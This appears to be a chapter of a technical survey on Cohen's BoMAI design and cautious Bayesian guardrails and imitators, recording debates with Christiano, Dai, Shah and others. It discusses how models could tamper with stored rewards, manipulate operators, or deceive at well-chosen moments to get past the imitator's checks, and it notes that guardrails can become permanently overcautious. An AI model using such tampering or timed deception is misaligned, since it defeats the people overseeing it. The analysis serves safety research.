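Cohen suspects that BoMAI is unambitious for its whole life, and says the title includes "asymptotically" because that is what he has formally shown. He argues that a property that eventually holds with probability one does not arise by accident. The sealed room, the short episodes and the penalty all operate from the first episode, so whatever eventually makes BoMAI unambitious should already be pushing it that way.

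Dai objected that this would be misleading if a malign hypothesis could control BoMAI before the benign model wins. Cohen agreed, but did not expect such a hypothesis to gain control. In any case, a guarantee about the limit is weak evidence about early behaviour. Hutter's theorem about MAP predictors also holds with probability one, but such a predictor can still use a false model for any number of steps.

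One argument is that BoMAI will soon learn that opening the door ends its reward. A mentor can open the door early in some of the first episodes, so that BoMAI sees its reward drop to zero each time.

But the memory-cell model predicts the same zeros. The computer stores a zero for each remaining step, so both models predict correctly as long as nobody changes the stored numbers. BoMAI can therefore learn from the mentor's demonstrations that an open door leads to recorded zeros, but only its prior can favour the belief that nobody can profitably alter the record afterwards.

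The other half of the argument, that BoMAI will at first know little about an outside world it never observes directly, also depends on the prior. The hypotheses include programs with detailed physics built in from the start, and one of these could rank first early on if the prior gave it enough weight. Cohen answers that the time penalty makes BoMAI use crude, fast models until the evidence justifies slower ones. That seems plausible if the penalty works as intended, but Christiano went on to question whether it does.

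### Trial and error

Christiano first asked why the proof needed the special prior. Whenever the MAP model and the true model disagree about something that actually happens, the MAP model loses likelihood on average. This can happen only finitely often, so there must be a last episode in which BoMAI acts on a false prediction, and $i_0$ can be any episode after that.

Cohen replied that the memory-cell model never loses weight if nobody tampers with the computer. Christiano answered that its weight does not matter as long as it does not change what BoMAI does. To act on an incentive to corrupt the memory, BoMAI has to take an action about which the two models disagree, and taking it tests their predictions. A model could also do harm by predicting low rewards for good actions, which BoMAI then never tries, but the mentor's episodes would expose this.

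Cohen accepted the point. He said he had restricted himself to designs that become benign without requiring dangerous behaviour along the way. In his proof, the off-policy predictions approach benign ones without BoMAI having to test them. Christiano agreed that this was a stronger aim, but thought the theorem did not establish it, because other models could cause trouble much as the memory-cell model could, and the theorem would exclude them only by letting them fail.

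Trial and error would also show only that BoMAI eventually stops acting on bad predictions, which is weaker than Cohen's theorem that its model becomes benign. A memory-cell model could still remain the MAP model forever if no plot ever looked worth trying.

Experience is especially unlikely to correct the memory-cell model. Suppose BoMAI uses it to start a plot that will change a stored reward from 0.8 to 1 a year later. At first the computer holds 0.8, so the model loses likelihood and BoMAI may abandon it by the next episode. But the plot is already under way, and when it succeeds, the record shows a reward of 1, as the model predicted. If BoMAI recalculates its weights from the record, the evidence now favours the model that led to the tampering. Christiano's argument avoids this problem because it assumes, as Cohen's theorem does, that nobody ever corrupts the memory.

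### Letting a human act first

In the exchange with Christiano, Cohen suggested letting the mentor choose every action for the first $E$ episodes. $i_0$ is still the later of two episodes: $i'$, after which memory-cell models never lead, and $i''$, after which the MAP model accurately predicts what happens when BoMAI acts. If $E$ is larger than $i'$, the mentor chooses every action for as long as memory-cell models can lead. But increasing $E$ also increases $i''$, because BoMAI can't test its predictions about its own plans while the mentor is acting.

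For instance, suppose a rival model has 1,024 times the weight of the true model $\mu$. It makes the same predictions as $\mu$ about everything the mentor does, but wrongly predicts that a certain plot would earn full reward. After any number of episodes led by the mentor, the rival still has 1,024 times the weight of $\mu$. BoMAI then tries the plot in the first episode it controls.

Cohen believed that with a large enough $E$, BoMAI would be benign in that first episode, and that any dangerous period would come later. This belief relied on an assumption that Cohen and colleagues call "No Grue" in the May revision and that the published version no longer makes. Under this assumption, a model that uses different routines for different actions starts with less weight than a model that uses one routine for all of them. If the rival in the example needs a special routine for the plot, the assumption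 rules out its head start.

Nobody knows how large $E$ would have to be. The May revision mentions a related option, making the mentor's chance of taking over rise so steeply with the expected information gain that the mentor handles every episode until the memory-cell models are gone. Cohen and colleagues had made no progress on calculating this setting, because it depends on the true environment. In the published version, a small enough $\beta$ probably keeps memory-heavy models from ever leading, by the earlier argument from Ville's inequality. The designer then doesn't need a mentor to act until those models are gone, but still has to wait for accuracy.

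Cohen concluded that once the memory-cell models are gone, BoMAI "has to be confused to be dangerous (like a self-driving car)". He could not think of a dangerous model that might plausibly lead during this period, but he gave that failure little weight because it had taken him months to notice the memory-cell model.

The comparison with a confused car is too reassuring. Such a car has usually misread the road, and its errors don't serve anybody's purpose. The rival model in the example is wrong only about the reward for one plot, and it can be accurate about physics, the operator's psychology and everything else the plot requires. A single confident false prediction about an episode's reward makes a model inaccurate in the theorem's sense, so "confused" models include some that would make BoMAI a very capable plotter.

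Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, described a harmful model that could be accurate about every action BoMAI takes. It predicts the correct reward for every action the mentor might take. For all other actions it predicts zero reward, except for one that it is meant to promote. Suppose the mentor's best action earns 0.7, and the promoted action earns 0.75 but has a harmful effect outside the box. BoMAI takes the promoted action and receives 0.75, as predicted. Better actions may exist, but BoMAI never tries them because the model predicts that they earn nothing. The model therefore never loses likelihood and could remain the leading model forever.

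Cohen replied that if the model selects the action for its effects outside the room, it has to simulate those effects, and his assumptions about wasted computation exclude such a model. If it selects the action on any other basis, he argued, it is benign. Shah accepted this.

The reply may understate the problem. A model could select the action it promotes before the episode begins. From then on, it would output the reward the operator enters if BoMAI takes that action or one of the mentor's, and zero otherwise. These rewards match a quantity that involves only the room. The formal definition of "benign" concerns only the rewards a model outputs, so the model seems to qualify however it selected the action. Cohen's theorem would then allow it even after $i_0$. In the published version, the model would still have to store its selection without using more memory than $\mu$, which might be possible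 because it never has to simulate the results of the actions it rejects.

### The lookup table

Christiano's most damaging objection was to how the first version measured simplicity. A model's weight depended on the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the model's machine. The time penalty applied to running the machine, but not to running the program that printed its description.

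Suppose that simulating the real physics takes at least $10^{15}$ steps per episode and that $\beta$ is 0.999. The time penalty is then

$$0.999^{10^{15}}\approx e^{-10^{12}},$$

which has the same effect as making the program about 1.4 trillion bits longer. Now consider a machine that contains a table of the correct predictions for the first $N$ episodes, for every possible sequence of actions and observations. It only has to look up each answer, so it avoids nearly all of the time penalty.

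With two possible actions and two possible observations per step, the table would have about $10^{60}$ entries for just 100 steps. But a short program can print it, given enough time, by simulating the physics in advance. Beyond the description of the physics, this program needs a few bits for the instruction to build a table and enough bits to specify $N$. For $N=10^{100}$, these extra bits should total well under a thousand, while the time penalty is equivalent to 1.4 trillion bits.

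The direct simulation wins only when specifying a large enough $N$ takes around $10^{12}$ bits. The Busy Beaver function, $\mathrm{BB}(n)$, is roughly the largest number an $n$-bit program can print, and it grows faster than any computable function. Christiano therefore estimates that $N$ must exceed $\mathrm{BB}(10^{12})$ before the direct simulation wins. Until then, some easily described $N$ is always large enough to cover the episodes so far and a great many more.

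This undermines the safety argument because a machine can look up a memory-cell model's predictions as quickly as the true model's. The time penalty was supposed to separate these models because one of them would have to do extra work during BoMAI's life. If a program has done all the work in advance, the penalty can't separate them until after more episodes than anyone could ever run. Christiano thought malign hypotheses would probably take over in the meantime, since BoMAI would become extremely capable long before the penalty had any effect.

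Cohen recalled that he had thought about precomputed observations but had not noticed how bad the problem was away from the limit. He conceded the point and estimated perhaps a one in five chance that malign reasoners would dominate, which he called very high for practical purposes. *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* records a \$90 prize for the objection.

He first suggested penalizing the time taken to print the description as well. The May revision took another route and made the prior depend on $S$, the number of internal states of a model's machine:

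$$w\ \propto\ S^{-2-\varepsilon}\,(c_1S)^{-c_2S}\,\beta^{\ell}.$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of steps allowed per episode, $c_1$ and $c_2$ are constants that depend on the type of machine, and $\varepsilon$ is a small positive number. Each entry in a table now needs its own states, so a short printing program no longer helps.

The change has a very large effect. If both constants are 1, a machine with about 40 billion states loses as much weight for its size as the direct simulation loses through the time penalty. With two actions and two observations per step, that many states can hold a complete table of only 17 steps. A table covering a single expected course of events could last up to about 40 billion steps, but it would be useless as soon as BoMAI or the operator departed from that course. Tables could therefore still matter in early episodes if the interaction were very predictable.

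### Programs that contain reasoners

The largest prize, \$120, went to Dai for an objection that does not need a table and that grew out of a question about quantum physics. As far as anyone knows, an ordinary computer needs exponentially many steps to simulate a general quantum system, so under a severe time penalty, a model that simulates the true physics would take an extremely long time to win. In the meantime, the leading model might be a program containing an alien superintelligence that predicts the operator with fast methods it invented. At some point, that model could make a false prediction that leads BoMAI to manipulate the operator's mind.

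Cohen answered that such a program must be slower than a simpler competitor. If the aliens predict using method A, a program that runs A directly does less work than one that simulates aliens, has them choose A, runs A and later deceives BoMAI.

Dai replied that the program with the aliens might be much shorter. Writing down a fast and accurate method for predicting a human could take many bits, while specifying a simple universe in which somebody has a reason to invent that method might take few. Dai compared this to the shortest program that would get a robot from a planet without technology to another star. That program is probably a general intelligence with a reason to travel, since a list of solutions to every problem on the way would be far longer.

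For the direct simulation of $10^{15}$ steps to lose only 1,000 nats through the time penalty, $\beta$ has to be about $1-10^{-12}$. A rival whose program is 1,000 bits shorter can then use almost $7\times10^{14}$ additional steps per episode and still start with more weight. A penalty mild enough to keep the true physics competitive therefore also allows a good deal of alien thought. With $\beta=0.999$, the same rival could use only about 700,000 additional steps, but the penalty on the direct simulation would be far too large for it to compete.

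Christiano supported Dai with a hypothetical case in which the laws of physics take $n$ bits to specify, and a fast approximation takes far more if a program has to contain it explicitly. Reasoners who start from the $n$ bits can work out the approximation themselves. Cohen countered that a search procedure without goals could also do this, and that the most useful procedures tend to have short descriptions. He also expected a general reasoner to run more slowly than a program built for one task. Christiano thought building the innermost part of one loop into the program would recover almost all of the lost speed.

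The dispute is about whether the shortest program that predicts quickly contains a reasoner with goals. Neither side could estimate the relevant program lengths. Cohen's claim that adding deception must make a program longer is the less convincing part of his case because, as Xu argues, reasoners can decide for themselves when to deceive.

They also disagreed about whether planning with a single MAP model helps. Cohen thought it made a takeover much harder. In a mixture, many malign hypotheses can add up to a dangerous share of belief, and he thought a tenth or even a fiftieth of the total might be enough. Suppose forty malign hypotheses hold 1% each and an honest one holds 5%, with the rest spread thinly over harmless models. The mixture is 40% malign, but the MAP planner uses only the honest model.

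Christiano saw no such advantage. He argued that the MAP model is just the one that is slightly more compressible than the others, so choosing it is much like drawing a model at random from the prior. On this view, if 40% of the weight is malign, the leading model is malign about 40% of the time. And if a single malign hypothesis rises to 6% in the example, the MAP planner follows it completely. Cohen's argument works when the malign weight is spread across many small hypotheses, but the earlier results on MAP prediction show how damaging a single leading malign hypothesis can be.

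Dai then asked whether any value of $\beta$ would make BoMAI both safe and clever enough to be useful. Cohen proposed starting with a severe time penalty and gradually forcing BoMAI towards slower models. Once BoMAI had enough data for human-level performance to be possible, it would exclude every model that used fewer than $s$ steps per episode. The designer would start with $s=1$ and multiply $s$ by a fixed factor after each episode, stopping when BoMAI reached human level.

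This could work if every malign model were at least some fixed factor slower than a benign counterpart using the same world simulation. With a factor of 1.1, the designer could raise $s$ by just under 10% per episode and reach $10^{15}$ steps in fewer than 400 episodes. The severe penalty would favour the benign model as long as the designer stopped before $s$ reached the speed of the malign one.

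Cohen said he needed to think about the idea more carefully. The idea assumes much of what Dai disputed, since a prediction method that aliens invented may have no benign counterpart with a similarly short program. The designer would also have to notice human-level performance quickly, because overshooting it by even 10% could remove the benign model's advantage.

### After the change to a memory penalty

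The published version replaced the time penalty, the amnesia drug and the assumptions that went with them. This deals with the quantum problem fairly well, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum computation with modest memory if it has enough time, and the published prior does not penalize time. The plan to raise the computation allowance gradually therefore no longer applies, although a designer could try something similar with memory cells.

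Whether the lookup table problem returns depends on the program weight $p_k$, which the 2020 paper leaves open. A table built into a machine's internal states uses no memory cells. If $p_k$ again depended on the shortest program that prints the machine's description, such a table could start with far more weight than $\mu$, and the loophole would be wider than before. If $p_k$ instead fell with the number of states, as in the May revision, larger tables would start with less weight.

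The 2021 rule that counts states as memory does not settle the dispute, because $10^{60}$ states count as only about 200 cells. The Space Requirements Assumption does not exclude the table either, because a table that runs out after $N$ episodes is not accurate about the whole future.

The change to the prior arguably helps Dai's reasoners. In the first version, a program that simulated aliens lost weight for every step they spent thinking. The published prior lets a program use unlimited memory between episodes without a penalty, so the aliens could do all their thinking then and leave a compact method for predicting the next episode. Cohen replied that such a program must be slower, but slowness no longer counts against it. He would now have to show that the compact method needs more memory than $\mu$ does, or that the program is too long to be the leading hypothesis.

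Christiano's remark about trial and error still applies to every malign model that needs no more memory than $\mu$ and is wrong about something BoMAI has not yet done.

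## Harm estimates and imitators that keep every plausible model in play

BoMAI runs this risk because it plans with a single model, which may be false. A more cautious agent could keep every model that is still plausible and take an action only if none of them predicts harm. As long as it kept the true model, the agent would not have to cause a disaster to learn that an action was dangerous. The designer needs a rule that drops most false models over time but almost never drops the true one.

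### A floor under the true model's weight

As we saw, Ville's inequality keeps the true model $\mu$ from being eliminated. The inverse of its weight starts at $1/w_\mu$ and never rises on average, so the chance that it ever exceeds $1/(\delta w_\mu)$ is at most $\delta$:

$$P_\mu\big[\exists t:\ w(\mu\mid h_{<t})<\delta\,w_\mu\big]\ \le\ \delta .$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, the true model's weight never falls below $\delta$ times its prior weight, however the agent acts.

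*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* gives an example in which this bound is nearly exact. Suppose the first observation is a 1 with probability 1% under the true model $\mu$ and with certainty under its only rival, and both models predict fair coin tosses from then on. If $\mu$ starts with a weight of 0.001 and a 1 appears, its weight falls to about 0.00001 and stays there forever, because their predictions are identical after the first observation. A safe agent may therefore have to keep consulting a model that looks very unlikely.

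### Two bounds on the probability of harm

In the same paper, Yoshua Bengio, Michael Cohen, Nikolay Malkin and colleagues use this floor to design a guardrail, a check that rejects a proposed action if it might be too dangerous. Each model $\nu$ gives a probability of harm, $P_\nu(H\mid h,x)$, for a proposed action in a context $x$. Nobody knows the true probability, $P_\mu(H\mid h,x)$, so the guardrail needs an upper bound on it.

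Their first bound assumes that every observation is an independent draw from one fixed distribution. The guardrail uses the model $\tilde\nu$ with the largest product of current weight and harm probability. With probability one, there is some $N$ such that after $N$ observations

$$P_\mu(H\mid h,x)\ \le\ P_{\tilde\nu}(H\mid h,x).$$

The proof assumes independent data and no duplicate models, so the true model eventually has the highest weight and keeps it. If another model then has a larger product of weight and harm probability, it must give harm a higher probability than the true model does, because its weight is lower.

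Like $i_0$ in the BoMAI theorem, $N$ is unknown, and before $N$ the estimate can be badly wrong. Suppose the true model has a weight of 0.01 and gives harm a probability of 90%, while a false model has a weight of 0.99 and gives it 1%. The products of weight and probability are 0.009 and 0.0099, so the guardrail uses the false model's estimate of 1% and accepts an action that will probably do harm.

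An agent's observations depend on its earlier actions, so they are not independent draws anyway. For dependent data, Bengio and colleagues prove bounds that hold at all times. The simpler one states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and in every context,

$$P_\mu(H\mid h,x)\ \le\ \sup_\nu\frac{w(\nu\mid h)\,P_\nu(H\mid h,x)}{\delta\,w_\mu}.$$

This is often useless. If $w_\mu$ is 0.001 and $\delta$ is 0.01, a model that has half the total weight and assigns harm a probability of 1 in 10,000 already makes the right-hand side 5.

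The stronger bound uses a top set of models. Rank the models by current weight, and keep a model if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. This top set, $\mathcal M^\alpha_h$, never has more than $1/\alpha$ members. If $\alpha<\delta w_\mu$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and in every context,

$$P_\mu(H\mid h,x)\ \le\ \max_{\nu\in\mathcal M^\alpha_h}P_\nu(H\mid h,x).$$

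This follows from the floor on the weight of $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, that weight never falls below $\delta w_\mu$, which is more than $\alpha$. The combined weight of any group of models is at most 1, so $\mu$ then always qualifies for the top set.

In the fair coin example from earlier, suppose tails would be harmful. After two heads, "always heads" is the leading hypothesis, so a MAP planner estimates the chance of harm at 0%. The mixture's estimate is 21%. The top set still contains "fair", so its estimate is 50%, which is correct. "Fair" started with a weight of 0.5, so a 99% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be just under 0.005. Nine heads in a row at the start would then push "fair" out of the top set, but the chance of that is only 1 in 512.

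Even with a correct upper bound on harm at every step, the risk adds up over the agent's lifetime. If the guardrail accepts every action with an estimated harm probability of at most $C$, the chance of any harm over $n$ actions can be as high as $\delta+nC$. To keep this at or below 2% over a million actions with $\delta=0.01$, the designer has to set $C$ to at most one in a hundred million. If the agent runs forever, the threshold has to shrink over time.

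The top set also helps with the problem of the altered memory cell. Let $\mu$ be a model in which $H$ means that harm occurred, and $\mu^\dagger$ one in which $H$ means that the computer recorded harm. No data can distinguish the two models while the recording works, which is why BoMAI needed a special prior. A guardrail with a small enough $\alpha$ can probably keep both in the top set until the recording first fails. If $\mu$ counts tampering with the record as harm, the guardrail can reject the first attempt. After a successful attempt, the guarantee lapses because the falsified record counts as evidence against $\mu$.

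### The exploding bandit

To test their guardrails, Bengio and colleagues simulated a gambling machine with ten arms. Each arm has ten visible features that are either present or absent, and a hidden list determines which features add to the reward. An arm's average reward is the number of listed features it has, and each reward varies randomly around that average. The agent starts by treating all 1,024 possible lists as equally likely and favours arms it expects to give high rewards.

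The machine explodes and ends the episode if a single reward exceeds a threshold, set at roughly the best arm's average reward. The highest-reward arms are therefore also the most dangerous. Otherwise, an episode ends after 25 steps, or sooner if the guardrail rejects every arm. The researchers ran 10,000 episodes for each guardrail at several values of $C$.

| Guardrail | Result |
|---|---|
| True harm probability (needs knowledge of the hidden list) | Almost no deaths for small $C$, many at $C=0.1$ |
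| Mixture's harm probability | No deaths for small $C$; frequent deaths and generally less reward than with the true probability for larger $C$ |
| Top set, $\alpha$ near 1 | Rarely rejects an arm, so deaths are frequent |
| Top set, middling $\alpha$ | Similar to the mixture, sometimes better and sometimes worse |
| Top set, $\alpha$ near 0 | Rejects almost everything, so deaths and rewards are both low |
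| Largest product of weight and harm probability | About as cautious as the top set with low $\alpha$ |

Even the guardrail that uses the true probability lets the agent die often at $C=0.1$, because a 10% risk at each of 25 steps adds up to a 93% chance of death.

The experiment also shows that a stronger guarantee reduces what the agent can earn. Each list starts with a weight of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees a correct upper bound with probability at least $1-1024\alpha$. A 99% guarantee requires $\alpha$ to be about 0.00001, and with $\alpha$ near zero the guardrail blocks nearly every arm. Larger values of $\alpha$ let the agent earn more, but they make the guarantee weak or vacuous.

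In a separate test without a guardrail, when $\alpha$ was large, the top set's estimate was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees. But for arms with a true harm probability of 50%, the estimate was usually too low at these values of $\alpha$. The good overall record came from less dangerous arms, where an error matters less.

Overcaution may be permanent, because a model that wrongly forbids pressing the red button never loses posterior weight if nobody presses it. Bengio and colleagues list this as an open problem, since some simple models may forbid harmless actions however much data the agent has. They suggest a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour might help.

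A practical guardrail would also need to estimate the weights of an enormous number of models and search them for the most worrying prediction before each action. The researchers suggest training neural networks to approximate this. But the proof assumes exact weights, and an agent might learn to propose actions whose danger the network underestimates.

### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

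An agent could avoid needing a definition of harm by copying a trusted person. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, design an imitator that learns from a demonstrator while it is already acting. Earlier theory in this field assumed that the environment resets after each episode. Their imitator gets no resets, and they make almost no assumptions about its environment.

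The imitator weighs a countable list of possible policies for the demonstrator, and updates the weights only when the demonstrator acts. It forms a top set $\Pi^\alpha_h$ by the same rule as above. For each action, it then takes the lowest probability that any policy in the top set gives that action:

$$\pi^i(a\mid h)=\min_{\pi\in\Pi^\alpha_h}\pi(a\mid h),\qquad \theta(h)=1-\sum_a\pi^i(a\mid h).$$

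If the policies disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. The imitator uses the remaining probability, $\theta$, to ask the demonstrator to choose the action. For example:

| | Action A | Action B | Ask the demonstrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.70 | 0.30 | |
| Second policy | 0.40 | 0.60 | |
| Imitator | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

If the first policy is the true one, action B has a total probability of $0.30+0.30\times0.30=0.39$. This is 1.3 times the demonstrator's probability, and the factor is at most $1+\theta$ whenever the true policy is in the top set. If the demonstrator would never take an action, the minimum is zero, so the imitator never takes it either.

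Write $w_d$ for the prior weight of the demonstrator's true policy and $|\mathcal A|$ for the number of possible actions. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays in the top set at every step with probability at least $1-\alpha/w_d$, and that

$$\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\theta(h_{<t})^3\Big]\ \le\ s,\qquad s=|\mathcal A|\,\alpha^{-3}\Big(\frac{24}{w_d}+12\Big).$$

The derivation of the constants starts with the average of the top $n$ policies, weighted by current belief. The squared prediction errors of this average add up to at most $6/w_d+3$. A policy that makes up at least a share $\alpha$ of the average cannot be much less accurate than the average, so its bound is larger by a factor of $4/\alpha^2$. There are at most $1/\alpha$ such policies, so the bound for the full set is $\alpha^{-3}(24/w_d+12)$. The sum contains cubes rather than squares because the imitator gets new data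 only when it asks, which happens with probability $\theta$.

The imitator can ask infinitely often and still satisfy the bound. If it asks with probability $1/\sqrt t$ at step $t$, the cubes of these probabilities have a finite sum, but the expected number of questions reaches about 2,000 after a million steps and keeps growing without limit.

### Do unlikely events stay unlikely?

The main safety theorem compares two probabilities for any event $B$ within the first $t$ steps. Let $p$ be the probability of $B$ if the demonstrator chooses every action. Let $q$ be the probability that $B$ happens when the imitator is running and the true policy stays in the top set. If neither the environment nor the demonstrator responds to who chose an action, then

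$$q\ \le\ \frac{t^2s}{\Big(\ln\dfrac{t^2s}{27p}-3\ln\ln\Big(1+\dfrac{t^{2/3}s^{1/3}}{3p^{1/3}}\Big)\Big)^3}.$$

The total probability of $B$ under the imitator is at most $q+\alpha/w_d$. As $p$ approaches zero, so does $q$. The imitator can start with no information about the demonstrator beyond its prior.

The proof contains an equivalent condition that is easier to use:

$$p\ \ge\ q\,\exp\!\big(-(t^2s/q)^{1/3}\big).$$

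An easy case has two possible actions, a true policy that starts with half the weight, and $\alpha=0.005$. Then $\alpha/w_d$ is 1%, and $s$ is $9.6\times10^8$. For the theorem to guarantee that $q$ stays below 1% over 100 steps, the event's probability under the demonstrator must be less than about $10^{-42844}$.

A cruder argument gives a much stronger bound here. Since $\theta$ is at most 1, the imitator can at most double an event's probability at each step, so $q\le2^tp$. Over 100 steps, it is enough for $p$ to be below $8\times10^{-33}$. In this example, the published bound is stronger only after about 290 billion steps.

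The result is therefore useful mainly when $p=0$. If the demonstrator would never cause an event, the chance that the imitator ever does is at most $\alpha/w_d$. This bound covers every step, and the designer can make it as small as desired by lowering $\alpha$. But a real person probably gives few actions a probability of exactly zero, and the proven protection is weak for events that are merely very unlikely.

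The weakness may lie in the proof rather than the algorithm. Paul Christiano asked whether the chance of a catastrophe could stay within a factor of $1+\varepsilon$ of the demonstrator's. In *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the forum thread about the paper, Cohen answered that he thought so but had not proved it. He was 75% confident that the algorithm was better than his bound suggested.

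### A travel agency with demanding clients

The paper's simulation suggests the same. A travel agent sends restaurant requests for three clients. For each request, the agent answers four yes-or-no questions, such as whether the restaurant should have a Michelin star, and says yes with probability 1/3, 2/3 or 1, depending on the client and the question. There are $3^{12}$, or 531,441, possible policies. A client quits if the requests so far fit some other pattern more than 100 times better than the client's tastes.

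Cohen and colleagues set $\alpha$ to $10^{-14}$. If all policies start with equal weight, the true one has at most about a 5-in-a-billion chance of ever leaving the top set. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps each, the imitator asked for help about 487 times per run, and no client ever quit. The imitator has something to decide only in the three-eighths of steps that involve a client, and it asked for help in about 4% of those.

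The theorem limits the sum of the cubed query probabilities to about $2\times10^{50}$ in this case. The actual sum cannot have been much more than a few hundred, since the cube of a probability is never more than the probability itself.

At step 1,000 of one run, the leading policy gave one request for the second client a probability of 22%. Another policy, with about a four-millionth of the leading policy's weight, gave the same request 11%, so the imitator used 11%. A small $\alpha$ makes the imitator consider such unlikely policies, but it also makes the imitator ask more questions.

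In this example a few hundred answers are enough because the policies differ in simple ways that soon show up. The guarantee requires $\alpha<w_d$, so the limit on queries grows at least as fast as $1/w_d^4$. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act alone at first, which should raise the weight of the true policy quickly if many rivals make different early predictions. It would not help much if the rivals behaved like the true policy throughout this period. The designer must also estimate $w_d$ to choose $\alpha$ and include the true policy on the list, and the paper gives no general way to do either.

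Cohen and colleagues propose using the same top set to fix the KL penalty that failed with an ordinary Bayesian imitator. They would measure an optimizer's divergence from the cautious imitator instead. As long as the true policy is in the top set, the cautious imitator never gives an action more probability than the humans do, so a policy within 10 nats of the imitator is also within 10 nats of the humans.

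However, the optimizer may have no acceptable action. If the imitator's probabilities add up to 0.7, an optimizer that always acts uses at least 0.36 nats at that step, so 29 such steps exceed a 10-nat budget. The optimizer must therefore sometimes decline to act and, ideally, ask a human. Nobody has tested the scheme, because the imitator requires too much computation to run. An ensemble of neural networks might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to rely on one where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that it covers all the important possibilities.

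### How many questions would treacherous models cause?

Cohen presented the imitator on the Alignment Forum in 2021, as michaelcohen, in the post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*. The inner alignment problem is the risk that training selects a model with goals of its own. Much of the debate that followed the post was about the number of queries.

Christiano described a case with $N$ hypotheses about the demonstrator, only one correct, and $N$ important decisions. On one decision, all the bad hypotheses recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single bad hypothesis disagrees with the rest. Every decision therefore sets one hypothesis against $N-1$, and the imitator cannot determine which side is right, so it has to query the demonstrator every time. If the hypotheses start with equal weight, the number of queries is about one divided by the weight of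 the correct hypothesis. Christiano thought this weight was probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$.

Cohen agreed that the number of queries could not be lower in such a case, but he didn't expect anything like it in practice. Most models with more prior weight than the correct model should fail early on ordinary predictions, and each answer would remove a large share of them. After that, the number of queries would depend on the weight of the remaining treacherous models relative to the correct model, and he thought a number proportional to this ratio was tolerable.

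Vanessa Kosoy sketched an algorithm that needs about this many queries. Suppose there are two possible actions, every hypothesis predicts one of them with certainty, and the malign hypotheses have a total prior weight of at most $m$. For each action, the agent adds up the prior weights of the surviving hypotheses that predict it. The agent takes an action without asking if that action's total is more than $m$ above the other's, because the malign hypotheses alone could not have produced that lead, or if no surviving hypothesis predicts the other action. Otherwise it asks.

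At first, each question removes about half of the surviving weight, because the agent asks only when the two sides are nearly equal. Once the surviving weight has fallen to about $m$, each question still removes at least one hypothesis. If the agent discards every hypothesis that starts with less weight than the true one, $w$, the total is roughly

$$\log\frac1m+\frac mw .$$

With $m=0.001$ and $w=10^{-6}$, this comes to about 1,000 questions.

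Christiano accepted the sketch for deterministic demonstrators. He expected random ones to require around $(m/w)^2$ questions, because a malign hypothesis could misrepresent them in many small ways. But he gave significant probability to $m/w$ being $2^{100}$ or more, and at one question per second, $2^{100}$ questions would take about $4\times10^{22}$ years. He also expected efficient learning algorithms to run a single hypothesis most of the time, so consulting $m/w$ of them could make every prediction take far too much computation.

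He arrived at this number by comparing program lengths. If accurate models of a person are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising for the intended model to be 100 bits longer than an effective treacherous one. Cohen repeated his view that deception adds length, so the part of the treacherous model that computes the truth should be simpler on its own. Christiano replied that part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole, because a short program can generate a long one and run it as part of itself.

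Cohen then pointed out that one query is enough to expose even a treacherous model with $n$ times the weight of the true model. Christiano answered that if one such program is 100 bits shorter than the correct one, adding arbitrary bits to it gives around $2^{100}$ programs of at most the correct program's length. Each could deceive at a different moment. Cohen accepted this point.

They also disagreed about when treacherous models would deceive. Cohen expected them to choose the same few valuable moments, so one question would often expose many of them. Spreading out their attempts would exhaust the humans' patience, he argued, but no individual model would benefit from sacrificing itself for the others. Christiano replied that a competent model would avoid those moments if it expected the imitator to ask for help then. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested that the models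 might all imitate the truth until it left the top set and then deceive together. Cohen answered that the truth never leaves the top set if $\alpha$ is low enough.

Cohen's answer is right, with probability at least $1-\alpha/w_d$, because the true policy's weight stays above a floor. However many treacherous models there are, an attempt by one of them leads to a question instead of a catastrophe. The dispute is therefore mainly about how many questions the operators must answer. But this can become a safety problem if they get tired of answering and raise $\alpha$. Christiano also worried that many such systems might stop to ask for help at the same moment, which could be dangerous if people had come to depend on them.

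### Does ordinary imitation need this protection?

If malign hypotheses have very little weight, the imitator will need few extra questions to guard against them. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even ordinary advanced imitators would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. An imitator that took over and let everyone die would therefore be easy to tell apart from a human, and an advanced imitator should imitate humans better than that.

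Cohen and Hutter then answer Christiano's malign-hypothesis argument, which they call the Cartesian Demon Argument after Descartes' imagined deceiver. In their version, the simulated beings choose an important and exploitable world at random and broadcast observations from it. Cohen and Hutter compare this with the hypothesis that the data come directly from a random important and exploitable world. They think a predictor should prefer the second hypothesis because it is simpler, as it needs no beings.

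They add that the beings have no advantage in finding the right data. A program needs many bits to specify where in the world the observations come from, and beings who choose a place at random are correspondingly unlikely to choose the right one. The beings would also have to be willing to devote resources to a scheme whose success they could never verify.

The argument about location seems sound, but the comparison of the two hypotheses is less convincing. To sample directly from important and exploitable worlds, a program needs a definition of "important and exploitable". By Dai's earlier reasoning, a shorter program might produce beings who work out a good definition themselves. Cohen and Hutter don't estimate the length of either program.

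They also argue that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, we should believe it about our own world. Christiano had already answered a similar suggestion from Kosoy in the 2021 discussion. He wrote that the simplest algorithm that predicts well on a computer may reason about which parts of reality matter, but that this is no reason to think reality works that way.

The argument that good imitators are safe also has a gap, because an imitator can be excellent on average and still deviate once. Like the rival that predicted perfectly until step $T$, it would be hard to distinguish from the truth until it deviated. Cohen and Hutter claim only that extinction is unlikely, and they may well be right, but their argument doesn't give a bound like $\alpha/w_d$.

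## Pessimistic agents that leave unprecedented events to a mentor

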